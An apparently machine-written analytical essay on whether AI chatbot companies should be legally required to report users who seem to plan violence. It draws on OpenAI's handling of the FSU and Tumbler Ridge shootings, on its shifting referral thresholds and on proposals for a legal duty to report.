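# Whether AI companies must tell police about users who appear to plan violence

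## The two shootings and what OpenAI knew

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the San Francisco company OpenAI. OpenAI runs software over their conversations to look for dangerous use. In 2026 a dispute arose over whether OpenAI and its competitors must tell the police when a user appears to be planning violence. It followed two mass shootings whose suspected perpetrators had used ChatGPT beforehand. The first killed two people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025. In the second, on 10 February 2026, the attacker killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

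O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's two-stage process in a letter to the Canadian government. Software first flags an account or conversation for human review. Staff then consider whether the user has broken the company's rules and whether the case warrants a referral, which means sending the user's details and messages to the police unprompted. OpenAI's referral threshold, the test a case must meet before staff refer it, requires a risk of harm that is both imminent and credible. The company wrote this test and applies it itself. The dispute is over whether the law should take the decision away from the company, and how much privacy its users would lose as a result.

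### Florida State University, April 2025

Shortly before noon on a Thursday, a gunman fired a handgun in the buildings and on the lawns around FSU's student union. He killed Robert Morales, 57, a campus dining coordinator, and Tiru Chabba, 45, an executive at a food service company (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). News reports give either five or six injured because gunfire hit five people and a sixth was hurt while running away, according to police figures in CBS News' *FSU mass shooting kills 2 people, injures 6; suspect in custody*. Officers shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old FSU student. He has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty.

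The local prosecutor's office later gave the Florida Phoenix, a non-profit news outlet, more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT. They run from March 2024 to the day of the shooting, roughly a thousand a month. Ikner asked almost daily about homework, clothes, haircuts, dating and losing weight. He also wrote repeatedly of suicide, complained that women hated him, and asked at least three times about Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Elizabeth Mall, a bystander injured in the attack who is suing OpenAI, says in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that in the last month the conversations turned to earlier school shootings, including one at FSU in 2014.

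On the final morning, Ikner asked the questions that look worst in hindsight. Within about two and a half hours, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, how much press attention such attacks receive, when the student union was busiest, and how to work his guns. He sent the last question three minutes before the shooting began. Ikner does not state an intention to kill anyone in any of the messages that the Florida Phoenix quotes. Mall would have every reason to cite such a message, but she relies instead on the topics taken together, which she believes should have raised "unmistakable red flags".

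The timing complicates that argument. A referral based on the last morning's questions would have had to pass from software to a human reviewer to the police, and reach the campus, in under three hours. An earlier referral would have rested on suicidal messages, extremist politics and an interest in past massacres. In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, a column for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Brown (2026) argues that each of Ikner's questions has ordinary explanations, that he may have asked them in separate sessions, and that nobody has shown that the chatbot still had access to the earlier ones when he asked the later ones. Mall responds that since about 2024 ChatGPT has had a memory feature, on by default, that draws on a user's past conversations. This shows that the product could carry context forward, but not that it had kept these exchanges or that any system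 for detecting danger analyzed them together.

Neither side has described any flag on Ikner's account before the attack. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, who is also suing, claims that ChatGPT did not flag or escalate the conversations, according to The Star's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026). OpenAI told the Florida Phoenix that it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, then identified an account it believed to be the suspect's and "proactively" passed the information to law enforcement. The spokesperson did not answer the outlet's questions about the date of that contact or how the company's reporting system worked.

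OpenAI has gone further in court. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a Florida federal judge to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In negligence law, that is a duty to alert police or a likely victim to a danger posed by someone else. OpenAI's statements to the press do little to support the claim that it could not have known. They don't show whether its software examined Ikner's messages and did not flag them, or was not set up to detect this kind of pattern at all. The difference matters because the first would suggest that the signs were too weak for the system to catch, while the second would suggest only that OpenAI had not tried.

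### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

The second attack took place in Tumbler Ridge, which has fewer than 2,500 inhabitants. Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at the family home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the date as 10 February and the number of people she killed as eight. Counts of the injured range from about two dozen to 27.

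Eight months earlier, in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's software flagged her account. The Wall Street Journal first reported the company's internal response, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises its account. About a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some thought the messages might signal real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules.

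After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account and kept using the chatbot. OpenAI has a system meant to recognise people who return after a ban, including those banned for violent activity, but it failed to detect her. O'Leary writes that the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. Because OpenAI had closed the first account without telling anyone, it lost track of a user whom some of its employees thought dangerous, and it had given nobody outside the company a reason to watch her. The Decoder notes that she had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox.

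After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which was investigating it. The public learned of the earlier flag about ten days after the killings, when the Journal published its story. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported on 21 February that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting and banning the account without referring it to police. Canadian federal ministers summoned the company to a meeting the following Tuesday. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary told them in her letter that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it were discovered today. She wrote that the revision had begun "several months ago", possibly before the attack. She does not say whether anyone reviewed the accounts that OpenAI had not referred under the older criteria.

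Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter 72 days after the attack (The Next Web, 2026). He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted police to the banned account. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has made no comparable concession about the FSU shooting. Its spokespeople have said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and is not responsible for the crime.

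### What the reviewers concluded in June 2025

The families and survivors suing OpenAI say that its staff recognised the danger but their superiors overruled them. Much of the anger over Tumbler Ridge depends on this claim, and the evidence is better for some parts of it than for others.

OpenAI has confirmed the outline. O'Leary wrote in the letter that software detected the account, and that people then reviewed it for rule-breaking and a possible referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. The company considered alerting the Canadian authorities in June 2025, as it acknowledged in an email described in Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, but chose not to.

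The size of the group and the split within it come from the Journal's report, but other outlets' summaries of that report differ on the important question of who decided not to call the police. According to The Decoder, some employees pressed for a call and management refused. According to Fortune, the dozen employees debated the matter and decided against it themselves.

On 2 September 2026, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints in a San Francisco federal court (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They also allege that the global affairs department, which handles public relations and policy under the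 political strategist Chris Lehane, then overruled the team, and that Altman ratified the decision. One of the complaints makes the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it to be true but cannot yet prove it from direct knowledge.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision. He said the investigators report to him and that politics and public relations play no part in their work. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether the investigators recommended calling the police. The plaintiffs' claims are therefore not equally well supported. Lehane's involvement is an allegation that the company denies. The Journal reported that at least some employees wanted to call the police, and Kwon's quoted remarks do not contradict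 this. The claim that the investigations team as a whole found a credible threat rests, so far, only on the complaints.

Both sides may also be largely right about June 2025. OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent. Reviewers may well have judged the threat credible, as the plaintiffs say, while whoever made the decision saw nothing in the messages to suggest that an attack was close. The shooting came eight months later, which fits this reading, although nobody can say what Van Rootselaar intended in June or how the ban affected her. If something like this happened, the staff's alarm and the decision not to call the police were both consistent with the rules at the time, and the dispute is really over whether a company should wait until a threat is imminent before it calls the police.

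On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in California who is hearing the cases, ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had fought to keep the logs sealed. According to The Canadian Press, Corley's ruling describes the user as someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", but does not specify whether she had done so before the June review. Outsiders should be able to judge from the logs how alarming the messages were, but not what the reviewers recommended or who turned them down. To establish that, the plaintiffs will need OpenAI's internal records or its employees' testimony.

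### How the two cases differ

Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI reviewed the shooter's account but did not alert the police. The company says it could not have known about the FSU shooting in advance. A rule that would have changed the outcome of one shooting might not have affected the other, though people on every side of the dispute tend to cite them together as examples of the same failure.

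A law requiring companies to report any user whom their own reviewers considered a credible threat would have sent Van Rootselaar's name to the RCMP, if the plaintiffs are right about the June review. It would not have led to a report on Ikner, because on the available evidence no employee had read his messages. To cover a case like his, the law would also have to specify what companies must look for. That would mean scanning everyone's conversations more closely and wrongly flagging more people as dangerous.

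The main objection to reporting is that a few killers are very hard to pick out from an enormous number of harmless users. Its force varies in the same way. It is strong for FSU, where the messages contained no declared plan. It is weaker for Tumbler Ridge, where software had already flagged the account and about a dozen people had discussed it. It still has some force there, because one cannot say how far this account stood out without knowing how many similar accounts the same staff reviewed that year that belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Van Rootselaar's second account falls between the two cases, because OpenAI failed to find her even though it had specific reason to look for her and a system built to do so.

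Four positions have formed around these facts. OpenAI defends letting its own trained staff, advised by outside experts, decide case by case whom to report. Others want the law to decide. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge expose the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Opponents of compelled reporting, in which a statute requires companies to report and penalizes those that don't, agree with Brown that useless reports would overwhelm the police and draw innocent people into encounters that could endanger their liberty and even their lives. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, blames what the chatbot told the gunman, and Fortune (2026) reports that he has opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI is responsible for it.

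## How chatbot companies decide whom to report, and why they want to keep the decision

OpenAI's position is already in practice. The company published its fullest account of how its staff choose whom to report on 28 April 2026, eleven weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Before the shooting, it had described the procedure in a short paragraph of a 2025 post about users in distress.

### From flag to referral

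OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools used for initial screening. They include classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories; reasoning models, which can work through a long passage before reaching a conclusion; and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be harmful. The tools examine users' behaviour as well as their words, and flag an account or conversation when they detect a possible breach of the rules.

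A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior over time. The reviewer may dismiss the case, mark it as low risk, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for a closer look. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the people who review threats to others as "a small team". Neither post gives the number of flags this team receives or the time a reviewer spends on each. Careful review is expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and without these figures outsiders can't tell how much of it takes place.

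OpenAI bans users for serious breaches of its rules. It says it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and that users can appeal. Most cases end there, and nobody outside the company hears of them. Breaking the rules is enough for a ban, but OpenAI refers a case to the police only if somebody may be in danger. Van Rootselaar's account had broken the rules, but the company judged at the time that it did not indicate such a danger.

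When a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the risk using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria". Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI has described this stage only in outline, without setting out the criteria. If the investigators find that a case meets the referral threshold, the company notifies the police.

Referrals can reach police slowly. In a Brazilian case that OpenAI cites as a success, the company told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Such an indirect route is poorly suited to a threat that is supposed to be imminent. Canadian ministers asked for a shorter one, and O'Leary promised them direct points of contact with Canadian police.

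The last step is the check for banned users who come back, which failed in Van Rootselaar's case. WTOP (2026) reported that she "somehow evaded" it, and OpenAI has offered little further explanation. O'Leary promised to strengthen the check and focus on the highest-risk offenders. The check deserves more attention than it gets, because OpenAI responds to most violent use with a ban, and a ban protects nobody if the user can open a second account. Even a perfect check would not stop the user from moving to another company's chatbot.

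OpenAI has since added milder measures that come before a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026). Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). The company is working on a similar alert for pauses. These alerts give OpenAI someone to tell other than the police, but only in families that have linked their accounts.

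### How the threshold moved

OpenAI has worded its referral threshold differently at different times. Staff applied one version in June 2025, but the public learned of it only eight months later, from O'Leary's letter.

| When | The test, in OpenAI's words | What OpenAI does if a case meets it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as O'Leary later described it | "credible and imminent planning" | Refers the case |
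| August 2025 | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "May refer" the case |
| February 2026 | "imminent and credible risk"; the user need not have discussed target, means and timing | Refers the case |
| April 2026 | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others"; same allowance | "We notify law enforcement" |

OpenAI has not published the internal protocol its reviewers follow, so some of these differences may just be loose drafting. But two seem meaningful. First, a reviewer can look for "planning" in a user's messages, whereas "risk" is a judgment about the future that a reviewer can reach without finding a plan. Second, in August 2025 the company could still choose not to report a case that met its test, but by April 2026 it described notification as its practice.

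The change that O'Leary called "more flexible" concerns three details of a planned attack: the target, the weapon or method, and the timing. Under the revised criteria, staff can refer a user who has left out some or all of these details, provided they still see a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary implies that such gaps used to count against a referral. She does not say whether a single missing detail was enough to rule out a referral, or what other evidence can now make up for it.

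The revision is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", which OpenAI kept. If a user says nothing about timing, reviewers must find some other reason to think violence is near. As an example, O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025, yet the attack came eight months after that ban. Perhaps her colleagues reread the messages and found signs of urgency that the first reviewers had missed. It seems at least as likely that OpenAI now uses "imminent" to mean something closer to "serious". If so, users and police can no longer tell from the published test when the company will refer an account.

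A looser referral threshold also doesn't affect conversations that never reach a reviewer. A separate setting determines how suspicious a conversation must look before the software flags it for review. O'Leary promised to reassess those settings periodically. That promise has received less notice than the new referral criteria, but it matters more for someone like Ikner, whose account is not known to have been flagged before the FSU shooting.

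In March 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, said that Altman had agreed to apply OpenAI's new standards to users whom the company had already reviewed and decided not to report, and to report any cases that met the test to the RCMP. A company spokesperson confirmed the conversation but not that commitment, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Solomon also said Altman had told him that the reassessment was under way. OpenAI would not comment on that to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. If the review took place, the number of old cases referred under the new criteria would be the best available measure of how much the revision changed which cases OpenAI reports.

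OpenAI has also worked on how ChatGPT itself responds to danger, introducing safety summaries in 2026. These are short notes that carry relevant context from one chat to later ones. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 4.93 for relevance. These results measure the chatbot's replies and don't show whether staff will report the right people. But the summaries do show that OpenAI can connect a user's separate conversations, which the plaintiffs in the FSU case say it should have done.

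On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced its latest round of changes, including the automatic ending of chats. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even when that detail is available elsewhere online. It will also limit the practical information it gives teenagers about weapons and security systems, whether or not they show any sign of violent intent. OpenAI announced no new referral threshold, and it did not define the "warning signs" that will make ChatGPT more cautious, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out.

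### What the referral count can show

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or slightly more than two a day. The service has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral per million users over three months, or fewer.

The figure is hard to use for anything else. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no total for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries' authorities received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest. Without an earlier total, nobody outside the company can tell whether the more flexible criteria produced more referrals. A low number could equally mean either that reviewers are careful or that the software misses most of what it should catch.

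OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about the Brazilian case, in which the suspect's lawyer denies his guilt, and the other was about cyberstalking in Florida. The Florida case suggests that the 200 include a range of threats, not only planned massacres.

### Anthropic and Google

Each company writes its own rules, so a user of Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot or xAI's Grok cannot learn from OpenAI's rules when a conversation might go to the police. Publicly known cases at two of OpenAI's competitors show how much can vary.

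Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, appears to follow similar steps. In a case from Bonita Springs, Florida, its software flagged a woman's chats about attacking a sheriff's office, and an employee read them. The company judged the threat credible and told the local police, who arrested her. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, takes this account from a local television station and does not mention whether the company also considered if the threat was imminent. Anthropic may have a lower threshold for reporting than OpenAI, or the reporter may have only summarized its test.

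The commentator Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two users to police within six weeks in the autumn of 2026 and has published no threshold for doing so. Brinsa counted only cases that became public, so two is a minimum and can't be compared with OpenAI's 200. One of the two users had allegedly threatened Anthropic's own chief executive. It is normal for a company to report such a threat, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't know whether Anthropic responds as readily when the person threatened is a stranger.

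The best-known claim about Google concerns Jonathan Gavalas, of Jupiter, Florida, who died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after forming what his father's lawsuit describes as a romantic attachment to Gemini. The legal scholar Lior writes in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that the suit claims Google flagged his account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks and never restricted it.

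If the claim is true, it is damaging, but how damaging depends heavily on what the flags were. "Sensitive content" is a broad label, and not every flag under it need have signalled danger. It is also unclear from Lior's summary of the suit whether employees read the thirty-eight flags. If nobody opened them, that would suggest the company had built a warning system without assigning anyone to monitor it. If employees read them and did nothing, the failure would be one of judgment, which is closer to what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege against OpenAI.

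The Gavalas case also falls outside the kind of reporting that most of the dispute is about. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In its April 2026 statement it likewise described notifying police only about harm to others. It directs users at risk of suicide to crisis lines and encourages them to talk to somebody they trust. It may alert the parents of a teenager in acute distress, and in April it said it would soon let adults name a contact to be notified. So a company with OpenAI's rules could flag a man in Gavalas's position many times without considering a police referral, unless he also seemed dangerous to other people.

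The two kinds of danger are sometimes hard to separate. Ikner repeatedly wrote about suicide and also asked about massacres, and the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases noted that Van Rootselaar had described herself as struggling with her mental health. One reviewer might see mainly a suicidal teenager and have a reason to keep the police out of it, while another reading the same messages might see mainly a possible attacker and have a reason to call them.

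### Why the companies want discretion

OpenAI begins its case by noting that people write about violence when they write fiction, study history, argue about politics or vent their anger. It says that a message that looks harmless alone can be worrying as part of a longer pattern. An alarming sentence may also be part of a screenplay. A reviewer who can read the whole exchange is better able to judge such messages than a legislator who has to define a reportable threat in advance.

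The Tumbler Ridge case supports this argument more than one might expect. A legislature that wanted a clear rule might well require a report whenever a user names a target, a means and a time. Those details were missing in June 2025, which seems to have counted against a referral. Some of the employees who discussed the account were reportedly alarmed anyway, which suggests that experienced people noticed something such a rule would have missed. On this view the remedy is to give trained staff more discretion, which is roughly what OpenAI says it has done.

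A law could leave the assessment to trained reviewers and still require a report once they conclude that a threat is credible. The importance of context is a good reason to let people who have read the conversation judge how dangerous it is, but it does much less to justify letting the company stay silent about a threat they have found credible.

The companies' second argument is that a fixed rule would produce too many reports. A company that is penalized for failing to report, but not for reporting needlessly, will send the police its doubtful cases. OpenAI told BetaKit (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*) that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and may intrude on privacy. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told the same outlet that a vast amount of what people write to chatbots could suggest some risk of harm, and that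 police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it. An expert quoted in the Lethbridge Herald (2026) said police do not have the capacity to receive it all. Lior warns that companies might also monitor less to avoid learning anything that would oblige them to act.

Discretion offers less protection against over-reporting than this suggests. OpenAI now faces dozens of plaintiffs who say it should have called the police, and a Canadian government that has threatened to legislate. Nobody has put comparable pressure on it over a user it reported needlessly. Its staff therefore have reasons to report when in doubt even without a statute, which may partly explain the total of 200. That total doesn't show how often reviewers get it wrong.

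The companies' third argument is that people in distress need to be able to talk. Users tend to see their conversations with chatbots as private, like writing in a diary or confiding in a friend (Osman, 2026, *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*). The woman arrested in Bonita Springs told investigators that she had used Claude like a diary, and she apparently did not know that Anthropic's employees could read it. If people expect a chatbot company to call the police when they voice a dark thought, some will stop voicing such thoughts, and the chatbot can't steer them towards help. OpenAI gives a version of this argument for not referring self-harm cases to police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

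This is the most humane of the three arguments, and I think it supports restraint in reporting better than it supports company discretion. A frightened user needs to know which statements will stay private, and a flexible test that the company can revise without notice doesn't give them that assurance. People might feel freer to talk under a rule that was published in advance, hard to change and truly narrow. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, sits on the Canadian government's expert group on online safety and favours bringing chatbots under the law. She warns that a badly set threshold could expose intimate conversations at the slightest suspicion of a crime, and says the government would have to draw any threshold very narrowly.

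### Who checks the company's decisions

OpenAI's critics mainly object that nobody outside the company can see how it uses its discretion. OpenAI wrote its old test and later loosened it, consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement on the revision. But these experts don't oversee the company, which chooses them and may ignore their advice. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University in Montreal argues that OpenAI made these decisions unilaterally, while no Canadian regulator knew its protocols or had the authority to scrutinise them. After meeting the company in February, Solomon said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake."

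The objection should trouble people who fear surveillance as much as those who fear another shooting. When OpenAI made its criteria more flexible, it increased the number of users whose private messages it may give to the police, and those users had no say. Taylor Owen, the McGill centre's founding director, told Osman that companies already monitor conversations without regulation, and that "we just don't know how and by whom and under what terms". Without a law, that monitoring would continue on whatever terms each company chooses.

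Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who opposes low mandatory standards for reporting, shares this complaint. He told BetaKit that OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable" and that the failure to report Van Rootselaar is clearer in hindsight, but he wanted much greater transparency. He said it should not take a meeting between a minister and executives to find out what a company's safety policies are, and he thinks a law may have to make companies explain themselves if they will not do so voluntarily. The Logic reported that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the changes in O'Leary's letter "cold comfort" to the people affected. Eby had already asked the federal government for rules on when AI companies must contact the police.

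OpenAI now has some outside supervision. In April 2026 Solomon said that Canada's AI Safety Institute, a federal body, had gained access to all of the company's "protocols" and was writing a report on them, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. This concession weakens the claim that no outsider knows the rules. But the dispute over June 2025 is about how staff applied a rule to one set of messages, and reading the rule can't settle that. The institute would need to see a sample of actual cases, especially those in which reviewers were worried and the company did not call the police. Solomon did not say that it had access to those. Such an audit would also need limits, because it would expose private conversations to more readers.

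The company has also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company says it will explain how it detects and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans, and that it alone will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share. The most useful figure for its critics would be the number of users whom investigators examined as possible threats but did not refer, as happened with Van Rootselaar.

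## The case for a legal duty to report

On 26 February 2026, sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia Premier David Eby spoke to reporters about a meeting with OpenAI. "These companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds," he said, according to Island Social Trends (2026). He wanted one national threshold for every AI company. His government has since lobbied federal ministers for one and sued OpenAI in California. A former OpenAI investigator and some legal writers want a similar rule in the United States. The Tumbler Ridge families and survivors are asking courts to hold OpenAI liable, not asking a legislature for a statute, but their allegations about June 2025 are a large part of the case for one.

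### Why advocates distrust a voluntary system

Supporters of a legal duty to report start from the monitoring that AI companies already do. On 1 January 2025 a soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the blast injured seven bystanders. He had used ChatGPT to prepare. OpenAI then created an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, according to *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. An automated system assesses users' activity and sends an alert when someone seems to be growing more dangerous, as it did with Van Rootselaar in June 2025.

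In a case like hers, OpenAI's employees had already read the messages, so a duty to report would not make the company open anyone's messages for the first time. This is a good answer to people who fear a new system of surveillance, but a weaker one to people who worry about what happens after the messages are read, because police can search a home or detain someone, while OpenAI can close an account.

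In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, the legal scholar Lior (2026) compares AI companies with therapists, whom courts in most US states expect to act when a patient seriously threatens someone. Therapists must breach strict confidentiality to give a warning. AI companies in the United States work under much looser rules, and Lior thinks this makes a duty to warn easier to justify for them. One could instead argue that if people confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, lawmakers should strengthen confidentiality rules before they add a duty to disclose.

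Advocates also stress that only the AI company can see the warning. Users of a social network can see a threat and call the police themselves, but nobody else sees a conversation with ChatGPT, so only OpenAI could have reported Van Rootselaar's messages. British Columbia says in its lawsuit, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Weichel (2026) quotes this line in *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* and notes that no court has tested the province's allegations. The call would have come eight months before the attack, and its value depends on what officers would have done with the information.

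In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a short article for a University of Minnesota law journal, Van Dort concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not alerting police, and would not have broken American law either. Canada's private-sector privacy statute and the US Stored Communications Act, which limits when communications providers may disclose what users write, both allow disclosure in an emergency but do not require it.

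Reporting a user, on the other hand, has drawbacks for the company. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told the Times that the company was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might reflect badly on its technology. A report about a planned shooting may have to include whatever the chatbot contributed to the plan. OpenAI's explanation is that needless reports distress people who have done nothing wrong. The company may have both motives, and both discourage reporting. The law firm Edelson asks in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) whether the company's policies took account of the risk of not reporting, or only of reporting too much. The firm was looking for clients when it wrote this, but the question is fair, and OpenAI has not published the criteria needed to answer it.

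AI companies risk more by not reporting a user now than they did in June 2025. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over one decision not to call the police. But a lawsuit penalises a company only after someone has died, and only if a court finds that the company owed a duty to warn. A statute could penalise a company for not reporting, whether or not an attack followed.

OpenAI built AutoInvestigator after the Las Vegas explosion and announced more flexible referral criteria after the killings in Tumbler Ridge. Advocates conclude that the company improves its rules only when people get hurt. That may go too far, because O'Leary wrote that work on the new criteria had begun months before her letter. But OpenAI's rules are voluntary. Even if they were excellent, the company could tighten its referral threshold again, and the rules would not apply to Google or Anthropic. Rick Glumac, British Columbia's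 minister of state for AI, asked for "consistent, Canada-wide standards for all AI companies" in a statement from the B.C. government (2026).

Advocates often compare chatbot companies with other businesses that have to report. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points out that banks must flag transactions linked to money laundering, and that health professionals must report when a patient seriously threatens others. Marple wants chatbot companies to file something like the banks' suspicious-activity reports. The bank comparison supports the principle that a private company can have a duty to report its customers, but it is less helpful as a guide to practice. A bank reports to a financial regulator, which can store the report and look for patterns. A report that someone may be about to kill people is of little use unless someone acts on it quickly, which usually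 means sending officers to the person's home.

### Who would judge the threat

The advocates disagree about who should decide that a threat is serious. Marple thinks the police, not company employees, should determine which threats are credible enough to investigate. He says reviewers can learn much more about what a user is thinking from a long conversation than from a cryptic search-engine query about bombs. He concedes that some alarming conversations come from novelists, people indulging a fantasy, and researchers who invent threats to test the chatbot. Under his proposal, the police would have to distinguish these from real threats.

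Van Dort would have companies send a new tipline the content that their software flags as a serious threat, and a panel of experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would take a difficult decision away from companies that have a stake in it. A tipline that received reports from the whole industry might also make it possible to detect when a user banned by one company turned up at another, which no single company can do alone.

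The weak point in Van Dort's proposal is its trigger. As she words it, a software flag could send a private conversation outside the company, possibly before any employee had read it. She presents the experts as a privacy safeguard because they would keep most cases away from the police, but they would also be more strangers reading people's messages. If companies reviewed flags first, far fewer conversations would leave the company, but companies would regain some of the discretion that Van Dort wants to remove.

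Lior prefers a narrower duty. It would apply only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case, and it could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats. This proposal fits what the plaintiffs say happened in June 2025 better than the others do. It would require no new agency, and it would not affect the great majority of flagged users, whose cases reviewers dismiss.

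But it also lets the company decide whether the duty applies. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that investigators found a credible threat, while O'Leary wrote that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". If a legal duty had depended on that finding, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a strong interest in how the reviewers worded it. A workable duty would probably have to define a threat by the content of the messages, so that a regulator could later read them and disagree with the company.

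The threshold for reporting matters as much as who applies it. Van Dort's model would cover "credible threats of serious imminent harm", which is close to the test OpenAI already used. She admits that a mandatory law might not settle a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the messages did not clearly show that an attack was imminent. A law with this threshold could therefore fail to require a report in the case that inspired it.

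### What British Columbia wants

The province sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. Its account of the June 2025 decision matches the families'. Weichel reports that officials have said any proceeds would support the community and help build a new school. *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Niki Sharma, compared the case with the province's earlier actions against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies.

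Sharma also publicly called on OpenAI, alongside the suit, to strengthen its safeguards and improve transparency. Neither Weichel nor Omid describes the province asking the court to order a particular change in how OpenAI reports users. A verdict that only awarded British Columbia money would give every chatbot company a reason to call the police more often, but it would not establish when they should call. That helps explain why the province is also pursuing legislation. Sharma has written to federal ministers proposing changes to the Criminal Code that would create a "pathway to human accountability for AI's actions", though this seems to concern who answers for harm afterwards more than who must give a warning beforehand.

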